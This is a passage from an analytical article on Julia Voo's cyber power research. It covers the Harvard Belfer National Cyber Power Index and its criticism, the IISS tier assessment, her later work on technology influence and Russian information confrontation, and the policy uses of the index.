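Experts at the team's feedback workshops complained that a crude attack counted as much as a sophisticated one. Voo and colleagues accepted this as a weakness but said they could not judge technical complexity from public data. They added that complexity would be an imperfect measure anyway, because spreading disinformation may require less skill than stealing secrets and the best operations may never become public. In 2022 they added a second database, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It covers attacks on governments, defence and high-tech companies, and economic crimes costing more than a million dollars. This helps separate serious incidents from minor ones, but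 the database selects incidents by target and damage rather than by the attackers' skill.

The treatment of Russia's criminal hackers is harder to defend. Many ransomware groups reportedly operate from Russia, yet Russia got no score for amassing wealth. The authors explained that the Russian government does not openly aim to raise money through cyberattacks and that they had not scored its close ties with criminals. They had excluded non-state actors from the start because they wanted to measure what states could do. But they also described Russia's collaboration with these groups as a strategic and tactical part of its cyber power. If so, leaving it out conflicts with their own definition, which covers what a state achieves by cyber means, regardless of who carries out the work.

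Committee work is a smaller part of the index but overlaps with Voo's other research. In 2022 a country got 1 point for running the secretariat of a joint ISO/IEC technical committee, 0.75 for taking part and 0.5 for observing. A similar scale covered three ITU study groups, with 1 point for a chair and 0.25 for membership alone. The scoring notes are based on the assumption that higher marks mean more influence over standards, although Voo and Creemers had argued a year earlier that membership is not the same as influence.

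These marks belong to the intent score, where they make more sense. Sending experts to meetings for years is expensive, and a government that pays for it, or encourages its companies to, presumably cares about the outcome. The marks are still a weak measure of influence, and the capability indicators don't make up for this, since they count things such as international agreements and the staff of national standards bodies.

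### The IISS assessment and other criticism

In June 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, where Voo would later work, published a different kind of comparison, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), which covers 15 states and relies mainly on written expert judgement. According to C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower* (2021), the study took two years and was meant to help governments and companies see which capabilities matter most to national power.

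The institute's researchers assessed each state in seven categories:

- its cyber strategy and military doctrine;
- how it governs and commands its cyber forces;
- how well it can gather intelligence in cyberspace;
- how far it benefits from digital technology and relies on it;
- how secure its networks are and how well they withstand attacks;
- how much it leads in international cyber affairs;
- what it can do in offensive operations.

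The IISS researchers gave no numerical scores. The chapter on Britain, for example, calls it "a highly capable cyber state" and explains where its strengths lie. The researchers then placed each state in one of three tiers. States in the top tier have world-leading strengths in every category, those in the second have them in some, and those in the third combine strengths or potential strengths with significant weaknesses. Journals of India's *Report on cyber capability by International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2021) gives the full list. Of the 15 states, only Indonesia is missing from the Belfer index.

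| State | Index rank, 2020 | Index rank, 2022 | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| France | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Canada | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Australia | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Israel | 11 | 19 | 2 |
| Japan | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Malaysia | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| India | 21 | 26 | 3 |
| Iran | 23 | 10 | 3 |
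| North Korea | not shown | 14 | 3 |

The first edition of the index matches the tiers closely. Only Japan is out of place, ranked just ahead of Australia and Israel. The second edition matches them much less closely, ranking Vietnam and Iran above Canada and Israel. Real changes between 2020 and 2022 may explain some of the mismatch, but the attack rule and the new wealth objective probably explain more.

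Greenwood (2021) reported in *Israel ranked among strongest global cyber powers* that the institute considered Israel's offensive capacity well developed and thought Israel was ready to use it in many circumstances. Unlike a fixed set of public indicators, expert judgement can allow for a country's secrecy. The two projects also differ over China. Rosenbach saw it as almost a peer of the United States, while the IISS put the United States alone in the top tier. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that IISS researchers thought Russia would have to improve its cyber security, win a larger share of the digital market and probably develop better offensive tools to join the top tier.

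The tiers have weaknesses too. They are so coarse that China and Australia share one. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, a trade-press commentary, objected that the researchers had not stated the assumptions behind them. A reader who disagrees with a rank in the Belfer index can at least trace it to particular indicators.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Ranking National Cyber Power*, welcomed the index as the start of a conversation but thought its criteria and method needed debate. When readers of his blog objected to Israel's low ranking, he asked them which specific errors had caused it. Most replied with general points about secrecy, though one looked up Israel's rank on each objective and suggested that its strengths were one-sided. Schneier later commented on drafts of the second edition.

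There is little academic criticism of the index, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed article devoted to testing it. Students at Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA) covered it and the IISS tiers in a review of cyber power rankings. Researchers should be able to test at least the first edition, because the Belfer Center offers the 2020 dataset alongside the report. They could remove the attack rule, recalculate the scores and see which countries' rankings change.

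## What has she worked on since, and who has used the Harvard research?

After the second edition of the index came out in September 2022, Voo shifted her focus towards what she calls technology influence, the power a country gains when others use its technology or follow its rules. She then took over an IISS research programme that tracks what states do in cyberspace.

### Technology influence

Her interest in the subject goes back to 2016, when she was working for the British government in Beijing. She told BAE Systems in April 2023 that she had noticed Chinese representatives in senior posts at three important standards organisations, as part of a broader plan for cyberspace. She said nobody could tell her why this mattered or what it meant for other countries.

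By 2023, Voo had distinguished two ways for a country to gain influence through technology. De jure influence comes through formal rules, such as international technical standards, while de facto influence comes from the market, when companies sell so many products that everyone else has to work with them.

Voo thought governments had become more interested because the technological gap between the leading states and the rest was shrinking. States that had led for decades felt they had to intervene to keep their advantage, and began to tie technology policy to national security. Her explanation fits the recent change in Britain and the United States better than it fits China's behaviour, since Beijing was already promoting its own standards in 2006. Voo allowed for this, noting that some countries had set out their plans for cyberspace more than a decade earlier.

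Her interviewer, Miriam Howe, asked whether a country should define its technology strategy in response to an adversary. Voo replied that the idea of an adversary can create the political will to spend money on a long-term problem, but she warned against building a strategy around a single one. A government that thinks only about blocking China could easily neglect one of her own recommendations, made with Creemers, that European governments help poorer countries send delegations to standards meetings.

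She placed Britain somewhere between two models of internet governance. One, associated with Silicon Valley, lets companies, engineers and users settle matters by consensus while private firms run the networks. The other is cyber sovereignty, in which the state decides. She described the British approach as a combination of resilience, less dependence on foreign suppliers and more influence overseas. She also pointed out that most of the largest technology companies are American, and that the United States and EU countries disagree about how to regulate them. This makes independence from foreign suppliers harder to achieve, because a country can remove Chinese equipment and still depend on American companies for much of what its citizens do online.

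Voo also argued that a national cyber strategy should protect individuals as much as it strengthens the state. Her index doesn't measure that protection, and a government gains points for monitoring its own population because domestic surveillance is one of the index's objectives. This doesn't contradict her argument, since the index measures power rather than how well a state uses it, and a high rank doesn't imply approval.

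### The Cyber Power Matrix

According to Singapore International Cyber Week, Voo's IISS programme studies strategic competition and future warfare, focusing on new cyber strategies and fast-developing information technologies. In October 2024 the programme released a trial version of its Cyber Power Matrix, and one of its research fellows, Virpratap Vikram Singh, explained the project in an interview with Naicker.

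The Matrix started as an internal collection of information about state activity in cyberspace, with data going back to 2001. The team then turned it into an interactive platform that other researchers could use, and planned to keep adding to it. It covers what Singh called the physical, logical and virtual layers of cyberspace. The physical layer is equipment such as cables. The logical layer usually means the software and protocols that move data across that equipment, and the virtual layer usually means the accounts and information that people encounter online.

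The Harvard index turns each state's intent and capability into one score at one moment, while Singh described the Matrix as a running record of what states have done, with no mention of scores or ranks. The IISS also defines cyber power differently, as a state's ability to project power in cyberspace, achieve strategic objectives and exert influence globally. This definition is outward-looking, so domestic surveillance fits it less easily.

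Submarine cables show what a record of this kind can pick up that a ranking would probably miss. Singh put the average repair time for a cable at about 40 days, a long time for an island with only one or two. Small Pacific states need agreements with larger ones to get new cables at all, which gives the larger states a source of influence. He contrasted the Solomon Islands' dealings with China with Fiji's decision to strengthen its connections with the United States. He also cited Taiwan's Matsu Islands, which lost their internet connection when Chinese vessels cut both of their cables within days of each other. (Singh dated this to February 2022, but it happened in February 2023.)

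Singh was reluctant to get ahead of the team's analysis, but he named three trends. More states were trying to exert influence in cyberspace, Western states and their allies were reporting more incidents, and governments were increasingly building alliances by publicly naming the states behind attacks. The second and third trends make the first harder to confirm, because if victims report more and governments accuse more, a database will show growing activity even if the number of attacks stays the same. The Harvard index has a similar problem, since a state's rank depends partly on whether other governments find it useful to accuse that state in public.

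The IISS planned a full launch for 2025, but it is unclear whether that version appeared.

### Russia's information confrontation

Voo's most substantial known publication at the IISS is *Russia's Information Confrontation Doctrine in Practice* (2025), a 36-page report she and Singh wrote. It covers how Russia has applied the doctrine since 2014, Russia's aims and the implications for others. The institute held an online event on the report in June 2025.

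Information confrontation is the Russian state's term for using information, offensively or defensively, to reach political, economic and military goals in peace and war. It covers both hacking and propaganda, which Western governments tend to treat as separate problems. Russian military writers divide it into a psychological side, aimed continuously at soldiers and populations, and a technological side, aimed at an enemy's systems during armed conflict. In practice the two often overlap, as when Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016 and the stolen material became useful for influencing an election.

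The subject fits Voo's broader argument that cyber power involves much more than destructive attacks. It also raises the question of how much states gain from their operations, which her index did not address.

Gelati and Martino took up that question in *Doctrine-to-Deployment*, a 2026 conference paper, and criticised Voo and Singh's IISS report. They thought the report lacked a theoretical framework and a method for comparing cases, and so could not establish whether Russia's state-backed hacking groups serve a strategic or merely a tactical purpose. The criticism is part of one sentence in a review of earlier work, where academics normally explain why their own study is needed. Voo and Singh may also not have been trying to meet that standard in a policy report.

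For their own analysis, they asked the same questions about three cases: which group carried out the operation, what Russia wanted at the time, whether the timing and targets fitted that aim, and what the operation achieved. They tested two expectations, that the operations would match Russian state objectives and that they would bring Russia lasting strategic gains.

The first held in all three cases, but the second did not hold in any of them. In December 2015 hackers linked to Russian military intelligence cut electricity to 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored power within hours and Ukraine improved its defences. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malware in a software update that reached more than 18,000 customers. They obtained information about American sanctions policy, and the United States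 responded with more sanctions and stronger defences. At the start of the 2022 invasion, an attack on satellite modems disrupted Ukrainian military communications, but the Ukrainians had other ways to communicate. An attack that April could have cut power to more than two million people, but it failed.

Gelati and Martino concluded that the groups are useful tactical instruments whose successes provoke responses that limit the gains. Their conclusion is convincing for the attacks on Ukraine's power supply, but less so for SolarWinds, because stolen intelligence can remain useful for years and outsiders cannot see what Russia did with it. The study also covers only operations that investigators discovered and confidently attributed, so it may miss the most successful ones.

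Even so, the finding raises a doubt about the Harvard index, which gives states credit for attributed operations largely regardless of their results. If Russia's best-known attacks brought it little lasting benefit, counting them probably overstates its power.

### What she has said about AI

There is little public record of Voo's work on artificial intelligence. She first dealt with it as a trade official. In a podcast with AttackIQ, recorded soon after the 2020 index, she recalled joining the embassy's trade policy team just after the 2016 Brexit referendum. China was drafting and introducing its Cybersecurity Law, and its AI Development Plan followed soon afterwards. British companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market, and she had to work out what the new measures would mean for them.

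She found her social science training had not prepared her for this. She could tell that rules on cryptography or on keeping data inside China mattered, but not exactly what they implied for policy or for competition between countries, so she went to Harvard. In the podcast she treated the AI plan as part of this wider set of Chinese measures and gave no opinion on the technology itself.

She came closer to giving a view in a 2023 interview with BAE Systems. Looking ahead to smart cities and autonomous systems, she said that national strategies needed to consider ethical standards. Her examples were racial profiling, gender discrimination, and products that prey on people's identity or self-confidence. She also pointed to the data that companies feed into machines to generate predictions and marketing. These concerns involve bias and manipulation in systems that already existed. She did not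 discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or how AI might change cyberattacks.

Voo's former affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute does not show that she shared her colleagues' views on AI. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity conference organiser, listed her research areas as the Digital Silk Road, industrial policy and technical standards for strategic technologies.

### Who has used the Harvard research

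The British government made the clearest official use of the index. Its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published in March 2021, described the UK as the third most powerful cyber nation in the world, which was its rank in the 2020 index. This shows that ministers found the ranking useful for promoting Britain's position, but not that the index changed any policy.

Cyber power was central to Britain's national strategy for 2022. In RUSI's *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy* (2025), Conrad Prince, a former senior official at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described the government of the time as attached to the term and saw the next strategy as a chance to rethink that framing. The government did not necessarily get the idea from Voo's team. It is older than their index, as Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, had devoted a book chapter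 to it in 2011. Voo's team also included British officials, so ideas could have passed from the government to the index as easily as the other way.

Voo has been modest about the index's effect. In 2023 she called it a useful framework that "hopefully helps policymakers" see how the parts of cyber power fit together, from technical standards and data laws to cooperation with industry. She did not name a decision that it had influenced.

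The ranking can also support different arguments about competition with China. Rosenbach used the 2020 results to warn that China was almost level with the United States. Voo, discussing the same results with AttackIQ, stressed that a substantial gap remained even though China ranked first for intent. An official could quote Rosenbach to argue for more spending or Voo to argue that the threat is exaggerated. Although people often speak of a Harvard ranking, neither message has the university's authority. Voo and colleagues stated at the front of the 2022 edition that its views were their own and did not imply Harvard's endorsement.

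Winnona DeSombre, one of the 2020 authors, testified on China's cyber capabilities in February 2022 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She had also researched hacking threats in the private sector, so her appearance is better evidence that the commission wanted her knowledge than that the index was influential.

The standards study reached Dutch officials through the China Knowledge Network, which the Dutch government funds to improve its understanding of China. The study gave them a more sceptical account of Chinese standards-setting than many in Washington were hearing, though it is unclear whether any Dutch decision followed from it. In 2025, the Belfer Center published a scorecard of national cyber strategies. It is related to Voo's index but is not a third edition, because it assesses governments' plans rather than their power.
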